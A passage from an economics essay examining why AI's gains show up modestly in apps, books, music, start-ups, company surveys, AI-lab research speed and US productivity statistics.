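In a 2006 experiment that demonstrated this feedback, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let more than 14,000 people download songs by unknown bands. Some participants could see how often others had downloaded each song, and in those groups the hits were bigger and harder to predict. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but much of the remaining difference in success was due to luck.

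### Half a million apps in six months

The number of new apps in Apple's App Store fell by 48% between 2016 and 2024, then rose by 30% in 2025 to nearly 600,000, according to data from the research firm Sensor Tower in *The Vibe Coding Effect?* (Tilley, 2026). *The App Store Just Logged Its Biggest Release Year* (Appfigures, 2025) gives a slightly lower count for 2025 of 557,000, up 24%. TechSpot (2026) reported almost 560,000 more new apps in the first half of 2026. But downloads rose by only 3% in 2025 and 2% so far in 2026.

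Total downloads include old apps, so they don't show how new ones are doing. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) looked at new apps separately in four marketplaces: Apple's, Google's, the Chrome browser's and SourceForge, a site for free software. New releases had risen since mid-2025 in all of them except SourceForge, where they changed little. But total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't risen in any of the four, and a growing share of new apps found almost no users.

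This contradicts the simple model, in which more new apps of the same quality should have taken some attention from old ones. Either the extra apps are worse or people aren't finding them, and Demirer and colleagues can't tell which. Three months may also be too short for a good app to become known. TechSpot describes many of the new apps as low-quality clones. In *Coding Agents Are Reshaping the App Store*, a MacStories reviewer thinks the surge so far "isn't slop", but this reviewer mostly sees apps whose developers bothered to send them in.

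Along with distribution, the human work that follows coding reduces AI's effect on software. Demirer and colleagues also followed more than 100,000 programmers and estimated that the full range of AI coding tools raised the number of code changes they made by 180%, but the number of finished releases by only 30%. People still had to review the code and decide when it was ready. They fitted a model to this pattern and got a σ of about 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows it, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assume for tasks in general. However, the model is highly simplified and was fitted only to data on an early tool that completes lines of code.

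### Books that sell a little

About 100,000 new ebooks a month appeared on Amazon in 2020 and 2021, and over 300,000 a month by late 2025. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, ran samples of the books through an AI detector and found AI text in almost none from before 2023, but in more than 60% by the end of 2025.

Readers used the AI books much less. The AI books averaged 5.9 ratings each, compared with 81.9 for the others, partly because they were newer. After adjusting for age and category, Reimers and Waldfogel still found 61% fewer ratings, and the average score was lower too, at 4.22 stars against 4.46. Most of the difference in use arises because inexperienced and less popular authors are more likely to use AI. When Reimers and Waldfogel compare books by the same author, just over a third of the difference remains. The gap also narrowed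 between 2023 and 2025.

More books can still help readers if some of them turn out well. The 200 most popular new books in each category each month were no better than before, but those ranked below 200 were better. Reimers and Waldfogel have lowered their estimate of how much readers benefit from this, after subtracting what readers pay. In their January 2026 draft, they thought AI could eventually raise that benefit by a quarter to a half. In May they put the gain at 7% for 2025 and called it modest, as they still do in the latest version, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026).

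Sales data show AI books doing better than the ratings suggest. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, examined 14,419 mostly self-published novels on Amazon. Books in which more than a quarter of the text looked AI-written made up 20% of the sample and 12% of sales around their launch. But their share of all sales in the sample rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% in the second quarter of 2026. The most successful of these books sold 80,431 copies and took in $643,000. The sample leaves out books that hardly sell, which is one reason its AI share is well below 60%.

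Authors who don't use AI seem to be earning less per book. Chakrabarty and colleagues compared books with no AI text released in 2023 and 2025, and found that revenue per title fell in seven of eight genres. The exception was fantasy and horror, where AI had spread least and revenue rose by 35%. This fits the idea that AI books are taking sales from the rest, but the genres differ in other ways, so the study can't prove the cause. Reimers and Waldfogel found that established authors are still publishing as many books without AI as before, so they may be writing as much for less money.

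AI also crowded out stock images made without it, but Goldberg and Lam (2025) found that the quality and variety of the images sold increased. Buyers of stock images often want something specific, so a larger catalogue may help them more than it helps someone choosing a novel.

### Songs that few people hear

The French streaming service Deezer detects and labels songs made entirely by AI. In January 2025 it received about 10,000 of them a day. The numbers since then come from Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer*, Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud* and Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*:

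| | AI songs per day | Share of all new songs | Share of listening |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | over 50,000 | 34% | about 0.5% |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 1% to 3% |
| October 2026 | nearly 90,000 | over 50% on peak days | 1% to 3% |

Deezer found that up to 85% of the plays of AI songs in 2025 were fraudulent, typically generated by bots to collect royalties, compared with 8% of all plays. If 85% were still fraudulent now, people listening to AI songs would account for as little as 0.15% to 0.45% of all plays.

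AI songs may get little listening on Deezer mainly because the service keeps them out of its recommendations and editorial playlists. A service that promoted them might see far more listening. Poor sound quality is unlikely to be the main reason, since 97% of 9,000 people in a survey Deezer commissioned couldn't tell AI songs from a human one in a blind test, although they heard only three songs. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that even on Deezer, 57% of users have AI music in their playlists. Many of them may not know it, since 74% of streaming users in an eight-country survey thought they had none.

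Musicians can earn less when people listen to more AI music. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) explains that Spotify, Apple Music and several others pay artists according to their share of all plays. If AI songs made up 3% of the plays that count toward payment and total payments stayed the same, everyone else's income from these services would fall by 3%.

### Are more people starting companies?

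Americans filed 3.5 million applications to start a business in 2019 and 5.2 million in 2024, according to the Census Bureau. The pandemic, which pushed people out of jobs and shoppers online, explains the increase better than AI does, because applications had already reached 5.4 million in 2021, the year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Many applications never lead to a working business.

One-person businesses show a similar pattern. The Census Bureau counted 27.1 million American businesses with no employees in 2019 and 29.8 million in 2022, again before AI could have made much difference. The count includes taxi drivers, hairdressers and cleaners, and most of the businesses in it are nothing like a software start-up.

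New companies have also been getting smaller for a long time. A new American workplace opened with about seven or eight workers in the 1990s and fewer than five by 2011. AI may have continued this trend, but higher interest rates also contributed. The Federal Reserve raised its main rate from nearly zero in early 2022 to more than 5% in mid-2023, which made investors less willing to fund large teams. A tax change in 2022 also made it more expensive for American companies to employ programmers.

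A few AI companies have very high revenue per worker. Anysphere, which makes the AI coding tool Cursor, reached $1 billion in annualised revenue in November 2025 with about 300 employees, or more than $3 million each. But it pays much of that money to the companies whose AI models it uses, so its revenue overstates what its own staff produce. It is also one of the most successful start-ups in the world, which makes it a poor guide to the typical one.

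It is too early to know whether AI helps new companies survive. About a fifth of new American businesses close within a year and about half within five, and those rates have changed little since the 1990s. A company founded just after ChatGPT came out won't be five years old until the end of 2027.

An experiment can separate the effect of AI from that of interest rates, because businesses with and without AI face the same economy. In 2023, Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave a randomly chosen group of small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser that answered questions on WhatsApp. On average, it made no clear difference to their revenue or profit. Owners who were already doing well did about 15% better, while those who were struggling did about 8% worse. Newer AI might give better advice, but the result suggests that access to cheap expertise doesn't automatically bring in customers.

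No official statistic measures what it costs to win a customer, but a simple example shows why that cost matters. Suppose the charging app costs $10 a month and the average customer stays for a year, paying $120. If an advertisement costs $2 per click and one click in 50 leads to a sale, each customer costs $100 to win, which leaves $20 for everything else. If new rivals bid the price of a click up to $2.40, the advertising seller receives the full $120, and the app makes no profit even if AI writes it for free.

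AI can write and test better advertisements, but rivals can use it too. The cost of winning customers also depends on changes unrelated to AI. In 2021 Apple began requiring apps to ask permission before tracking people, which made it harder for small companies to aim advertisements at likely buyers. A rise in that cost since then doesn't by itself show that AI has crowded the market.

### Can a better product still win?

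Unmitigated Risk's *When Building Gets Cheap, Distribution Becomes Destiny* argues that if fifty start-ups can build almost the same product, the winner will be the one that controls access to customers. The essay makes an exception for companies with valuable private data but gives no figures to test its main claim.

Cursor is a strong counterexample. Microsoft had a rival tool, Copilot, and owned GitHub, where most programmers share code, and one of the most popular code editors. Anysphere started with no customers and built Cursor on the free part of that editor. Programmers switched because they could tell within minutes which tool they preferred. Medvi, the telehealth company with $401 million in sales, also started without customers, but it sold weight-loss drugs that many people were already looking for.

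Established firms can also lose an audience quickly. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) reports that Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, received 207,000 new questions in March 2014 and 986 in September 2026. The decline started years before ChatGPT, but ChatGPT then gave programmers a faster way to get answers, and the site's large audience didn't protect it.

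Distribution seems to be the main advantage when customers can't easily tell products apart, as with charging apps or background music. It matters less when one product is obviously better. But successes like Cursor are easy to remember, and for each one there are thousands of apps that nobody downloads.

Some customers may make their own software instead of buying it. In a McKinsey survey from mid-2026, cited by Malo and colleagues, 32% of respondents said their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build what it needed with AI. Yet bought software's share of American software investment still rose. The survey doesn't show how much money was involved or whether the home-made tools worked.

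Malo and colleagues point out that the cost of building includes checking, maintenance and the risk of failure. In an invented example, a scheduling tool costs the battery company $6,000 a year, or $18,000 over three years. Building one costs $500, checking it $1,000 and maintaining it $2,000 a year, for a three-year total of $7,500. But if the home-made tool has an extra 5% chance of causing a $300,000 production stoppage, the expected cost rises by $15,000 to $22,500, and buying is cheaper. Companies are therefore more likely to build simple tools than the software that runs a factory.

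### When software does the shopping

An AI agent could compare all thousand charging apps and pick the best one for a particular driver. That would remove much of the advantage sellers get from fame or advertising. Attention would still limit demand for some products, because a person who has an agent choose their music still has to listen to it. Agents would help new sellers most with products like insurance or electricity contracts, which take a long time to choose but almost no time to use.

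Early experiments found that AI agents had their own biases. In 2025 Microsoft researchers built a simulated marketplace called Magentic, in which AI agents bought from other AI agents. The buyers tended to accept the first offer they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times more valuable than a better product. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Amine Allouah, Omar Besbes and colleagues had AI models shop on an imitation retail site. The models avoided products marked as advertisements and preferred products that had an endorsement or appeared in certain positions on the page. Small changes to a product's description could greatly increase its sales.

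Newer models may choose more carefully, but sellers will also get better at influencing them. Whoever provides the shopping agent could become a gatekeeper, much as Apple is for apps. Existing gatekeepers have a reason to resist. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity to stop its agent from shopping on Amazon for customers. If online shops can block agents, small sellers may still depend on the shops' rankings.

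### Why batteries are different

Apps, books and songs cost almost nothing to copy, so one winner can serve everyone. But once the leading battery manufacturer has sold everything its factories can make, the next customer has to go elsewhere, which leaves room for a second and a third supplier. AI also can't add a thousand new battery factories in a year, because each needs a building, permits and a grid connection.

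The buyers are different too. A carmaker may have only a few dozen possible suppliers and can examine all of them, so a supplier can get noticed fairly easily. Getting a contract is much harder, because the carmaker has to test the cells, design a car around them and trust the supplier to keep delivering for years. Download figures don't show how long this takes or whether AI can shorten it.

A company that wins customers may still be unable to supply them. The Swedish battery maker Northvolt had orders worth more than $50 billion from carmakers including BMW and Volkswagen, but it couldn't produce good cells fast enough. BMW cancelled a €2 billion order in 2024, and Northvolt went bankrupt in Sweden in March 2025.

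## What do companies and national statistics show about the limits?

Northvolt won its customers before it discovered that it couldn't make enough good battery cells. Companies often meet their limits one at a time like this, so the obstacle a manager names in a survey depends on how far the company has got, and most companies haven't got very far with AI.

The US Census Bureau asks each business in a sample of about 1.2 million, once every 12 weeks, whether it used AI in any business function in the past two weeks. The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17% to 20% said yes between December 2025 and May 2026, and 20% to 23% expected to use AI within six months. These figures depend heavily on the question's wording. Until November 2025, the bureau asked only about using AI to produce goods or services, and about 10% said yes. Estimates vary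 even more across surveys. The Federal Reserve (2026) cites a review of 16 surveys, whose estimates of AI use at work in mid-2024 ranged from about 5% to 40%.

Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, analysed answers to a longer set of questions that the bureau added for a few months. The firms using AI employed 32% of workers. About half of these firms used it for sales and marketing, 45% for strategy and 41% for IT, while production, distribution and sourcing were the least common uses. Most used it in three functions or fewer, and only 2% of firms had cut jobs because of it. Only one business in ten answered, so the results may not represent the rest.

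### What firms say stops them

In an earlier round of the American survey, in the winter of 2023–24, the most common reason for not adopting AI was that it didn't apply to the business. Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, got very different answers in 2025 from companies with at least ten employees:

| Reason for not using AI | Share of companies that had considered it |
|---|---|
| Lack of relevant expertise | 70% |
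| Uncertainty about the legal consequences | 54% |
| AI would not be useful | 18% |

These figures appear in *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, by the AI Council, an advisory body to the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry (BCCI). Euronews (2026) lists data privacy as another main barrier.

The two surveys conflict less than they seem to, because Eurostat asked only companies that had considered AI and decided against it. Suppose that out of 100 companies, 20 use AI, 10 considered it and decided against it, and 70 never considered it. Eurostat's percentages describe only the 10. The American survey also included companies like the 70, many of which would say that AI has nothing to do with their work. Some are probably right, and others may not know what AI can do.

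### Why the answers can mislead

In its first year, the battery company might say in a survey that it lacks people who know how to use AI. It hires some, finishes the factory design in a week and then has to wait for a permit. A year later it has the permit but can't find electricians. A government that relied on that survey answer would pay for AI training, which would help the company design the factory but not get the permit or find electricians.

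Eurostat's list of possible answers has the same bias. Companies could blame costs, skills, old equipment, poor data, privacy, legal doubts or ethical concerns, or say that AI wasn't useful. They couldn't choose a grid connection or a shortage of customers, because the question was about obstacles to using AI, not to growth. The question also excluded companies that already used AI, which are the most likely to have run into the obstacles that come after adoption.

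The percentages show how many companies report each obstacle, but a common obstacle can cost little. Suppose 70 companies would each gain $10,000 from better AI skills, and five others would each gain $1 million from a grid connection. Removing the skills obstacle would be worth $700,000 and removing the grid obstacle $5 million, although only five companies would mention the grid. To estimate an obstacle's shadow price even roughly, researchers would need to ask companies how much it costs them.

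Companies have become good at predicting whether they will use AI. In late 2025, just over 20% expected to be using it within six months, and about 21% were, according to a US Bureau of Economic Analysis working paper described by TechInformed. But the reasons early adopters had given for using AI didn't consistently match what happened later in their industries. If managers are unreliable judges of what AI will do for them, they may also misjudge what is limiting it.

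### Rebuilding the factory around the motor

The answers about expertise also point to another explanation for slow gains. Companies may have the physical resources and legal permission they need but not have reorganized their work yet. Suppose an insurer's AI can assess a claim in a minute, but every claim still waits for a committee that meets on Fridays. The insurer can fix this without extra electricity or a permit, but it has to abolish the meeting, decide who is responsible for the AI's mistakes and give the committee members other work.

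Factories were slow to adopt electricity. Thomas Edison opened a power station in Manhattan in 1882, but electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power for American factory machinery by 1900 and didn't supply half until around 1920. The economic historian Paul David described this shift in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In a steam-powered factory, one big engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion down to each machine. Owners stacked the machines on several floors to keep them close to the shafts. Many of the first factories to electrify replaced the steam engine with one large motor but kept the shafts, which saved some fuel and changed little else.

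The large gains came when each machine got its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, in single-storey buildings with cranes overhead, and switch off the ones they weren't using. But this required new buildings, and the old ones still worked. Productivity in American manufacturing surged in the 1920s, about forty years after Edison's power station opened.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the *productivity J-curve*, in which measured productivity falls, or grows less than expected, before it rises. Say a company has 100 staff who make $20 million worth of goods a year. Ten of them spend a year cleaning up its records and redesigning its procedures for AI, so the company makes only $18 million worth and its measured productivity falls by 10%. The ten have built something valuable, but most such work counts as a cost in the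 statistics. The next year all 100 go back to their usual jobs and make $24 million worth. Measured productivity rises by a third that year, although output is only 20% higher than it was at the start.

Kristina McElheran and colleagues, using Census Bureau data on American manufacturers from 2017 and 2021, found that industrial AI lowered productivity and profits at first, mainly at older businesses. Earlier adopters that survived later grew faster. The AI they studied was mostly machine vision and similar tools, so the size of the initial drop may be different for language models.

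AI has spread through office work faster than motors spread through factories, as expected, since office work needs no new buildings. But much of the use is still superficial. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, while 18% of firms used it in a business function, so some employees had started before their employers changed anything. Good methods also spread slowly between companies. According to aiworld.eu, the gap in AI use between large and small companies in the EU widened from 24 percentage points in 2023 to 38 in 2025. EIG cites research by Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates suggesting that ideas were passing more slowly from the most productive American firms to the others well before the current AI boom.

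A company that hasn't reorganised has a kind of weak link, but the two explanations lead to different forecasts. If the J-curve is the main explanation, productivity will speed up over the next several years even without more power lines or faster permits. If other weak links matter more, reorganised companies will soon be held up by something else. Even a complete reorganisation may not raise long-run growth. Conversable Economist quotes Jones's observation that electrification transformed the American economy within fifty years, yet growth stayed near 2%. Growth might have fallen without electrification.

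### Forty-five times the code

AI companies are a good place to look for other weak links because they have plenty of expertise and their staff are keen to use AI. Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to a securities filing reported by the news site Infobae. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Claude also "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, though people supervise it and the estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

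A small team from the evaluation group METR studied Anthropic for 11 weeks and judged that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, not 45 times as fast (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). The main evidence is a combined test score that has been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Including other developers' models in the analysis lowers the figure to 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.

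Amdahl's law can reconcile the two numbers. If writing code once made up 51% of the work and the rest hasn't changed, making it 45 times faster doubles the overall pace. This is only a rough check, because AI has also helped with other parts of the research and the amount of code is a poor measure of useful work. AI may write ten lines where a person would write three. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Still, measurement error alone is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one between 45 and 2.

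METR's findings don't all favour the weak-link view. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. So weak links at Anthropic have reduced a large gain in coding to a moderate one in research, but research has still sped up.

OpenAI has published more about the individual steps. Its *Research acceleration* (November 2026) looked at tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and reported that its agents finished an estimated 46% of them unaided in October, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, gives the agents' success rates as 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the complex code that serves models to users.

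If a project needs ten days of monitoring and ten days of coding, and people have to do whatever the agents fail at, 2.1 days of monitoring and 7.5 days of coding are left for people. The project then takes 9.6 days of human work instead of 20 and goes about twice as fast.

| Success at monitoring | Success at serving code | Human days left | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79% | 25% | 9.6 | 2.1 |
| 100% | 25% | 7.5 | 2.7 |
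| 79% | 79% | 4.2 | 4.8 |

Making monitoring perfect would help much less than raising the serving code to monitoring's current level. The real speedup in every row would be smaller than shown, because people also have to check the agents' work and find the failures.

OpenAI published an earlier set of measurements in September, under the same main title. By mid-August its research organisation was running 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work, but OpenAI wrote that overall progress probably wouldn't increase as fast as such measures. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed someone to step in at least once. Agents spent very little of their effort on high-level planning, which people mostly did themselves.

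In one case AI did remove a bottleneck. Researchers used to wait for colleagues to help them fix broken experiments, and several teams held regular office hours for this. Agents turned out to be good at fixing them. Attendance at office hours fell during 2026, and one team ended its sessions and went back to improving its systems.

A restriction at OpenAI also provides a small test of whether computing power is scarce. On 7 August, the company restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments because of early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. The following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Researchers moved other models onto the freed chips almost at once, which made up for about 85% of the drop. If computing power had been plentiful, most of those chips would have stood idle. The replacement experiments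 were worth running, though presumably less valuable to the company than the Astra work, or it would have run them already.

AI may also be much less useful in real research than its test scores suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates of the length of task AI can complete 80% of the time with OpenAI's internal data. For the same models, the benchmark estimates are 33 times as long. Naam's figures imply that the internal length was only about 12 minutes. Some of the tasks researchers give agents may be impossible, which would make the agents look worse than they are, and Anthropic's agents may be better. But a company that plans around benchmark scores could easily overestimate how much work it can give AI.

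None of this evidence measures finished products directly. The closest is still the gap Demirer and colleagues found between code changes and releases in ordinary software.

### Buying AI and gaining from it

American GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Growth varies widely from quarter to quarter. A chart in Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) shows that the rate was 4% in the second quarter of 2025 and 0.2% in the fourth.

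A good deal of the recent growth comes from buying AI equipment. The bureau's first estimates for the quarter, in Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, give these annual rates:

| Type of investment | Growth, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Computers and related equipment | 37.4% |
| All business investment | 12.7% |
| Software | 9.6% |
| Housing | −3.3% |

An annual rate of 37.4% means that spending on computers rose by about 8% within the quarter.

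This spending raises GDP whether or not the equipment is useful. If a company spends $10 billion on a data centre, including $6 billion on imported chips, statisticians add the $10 billion as investment and subtract the $6 billion as imports. GDP is $4 billion higher that year even if the chips are never used. Gains from using AI should appear elsewhere, mainly as higher output per hour of work.

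Rainey writes that data centres squeezed out home building. That would be consistent with the shortage of electricians, and a boom in one industry can also push up interest rates for everyone else. But housing investment can fall for many reasons, and a single quarter's data isn't enough to identify the cause.

Figures for output per hour are less dramatic than those for investment. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gives these growth rates:

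| | Year to third quarter of 2026 | Average since late 2019 | Average 2007–2019 | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All business except farming | 2.4% | 2.3% | 1.5% | 2.2% since 1947 |
| Manufacturing | −0.1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 2.0% since 1987 |

Productivity is growing faster than it did in the 2010s, but only at about its average rate since the Second World War. The quarterly growth rate of 4.9% was the highest since 2020, but it deserves little weight unless growth stays that high.

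Moderate gains from AI could be hard to detect in these numbers. If the 32% of workers whose employers use AI became 3% more productive over three years, that would add about 0.3 percentage points a year to national productivity growth. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gave the first estimate for the latest year, and the revision from 2.1% to 2.4% was as large as that effect. The dip in measured productivity from a J-curve could also cancel out some of the gains. But a very large effect, such as doubling the usual growth rate, would be hard to miss, and it hasn't happened.

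Output per hour at companies outside finance rose by 5.0% over the year, and their profit per unit of output rose by 18.7%. Workers' share of business output fell to 52.7%, the lowest since records began in 1947. Machines taking over more tasks would have this effect, but so would high profits at the companies that sell chips and computing power. The totals don't separate companies that gain from using AI from those that gain from selling it.

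### From theorems to building sites

If weak links explain the modest national figures, AI should have made the most difference where a project has few physical or legal steps.

| Activity | What AI has made faster | Finished results |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Writing and checking proofs | Solutions to long-standing open problems |
| AI research | Code per engineer, up more than 45-fold at Anthropic | Models improving about twice as fast |
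| Other software | Code changes, up 180% | Releases up 30% |
| New medicines | Design, which took 18 months for rentosertib | Development in 2025 as slow as at any point in the past decade |
| Manufacturing | Mostly office work so far | Output per hour down 0.1% in a year |

The order is roughly what the weak-link view predicts. A proof needs no permit or building, and a computer can check it. Software has to pass human review, and a drug has to go through years of trials. Hardly anyone pays for theorems, so mathematics is also an example of how a revolution in one activity may not show up in national statistics.

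Other causes would produce much the same order. AI developers can train their models most easily on work that a computer can check, so AI may be better at proofs and programs than at anything a factory needs. Companies in information, finance and professional services also use AI far more than manufacturers and shops do, and data from sectors that barely use AI can't show what would limit their growth if they used it more.

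Some slow sectors were slow long before AI. Manufacturing productivity grew by only 0.1% a year between 2007 and 2019, so its stagnation in 2026 needs no new explanation. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson found that output per American construction worker was about 40% lower in 2020 than in 1970. Health care output is hard to measure, because a hospital that catches a disease early may record fewer treatments.

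Comparisons within one activity avoid most of these problems. Demirer and colleagues compared coding with releases in the same industry, over the same period, and with AI that was clearly good at coding. The gap they found between the two is good evidence of a weak link in software, though it doesn't show that the link is permanent. Companies may be partway down a J-curve, with review procedures that suit the amount of code people used to write by hand. If releases catch up as companies change those procedures, the delay was mostly organisational, but if the amount of code keeps growing and the number of releases doesn't, the scarce input is reviewers' judgement.
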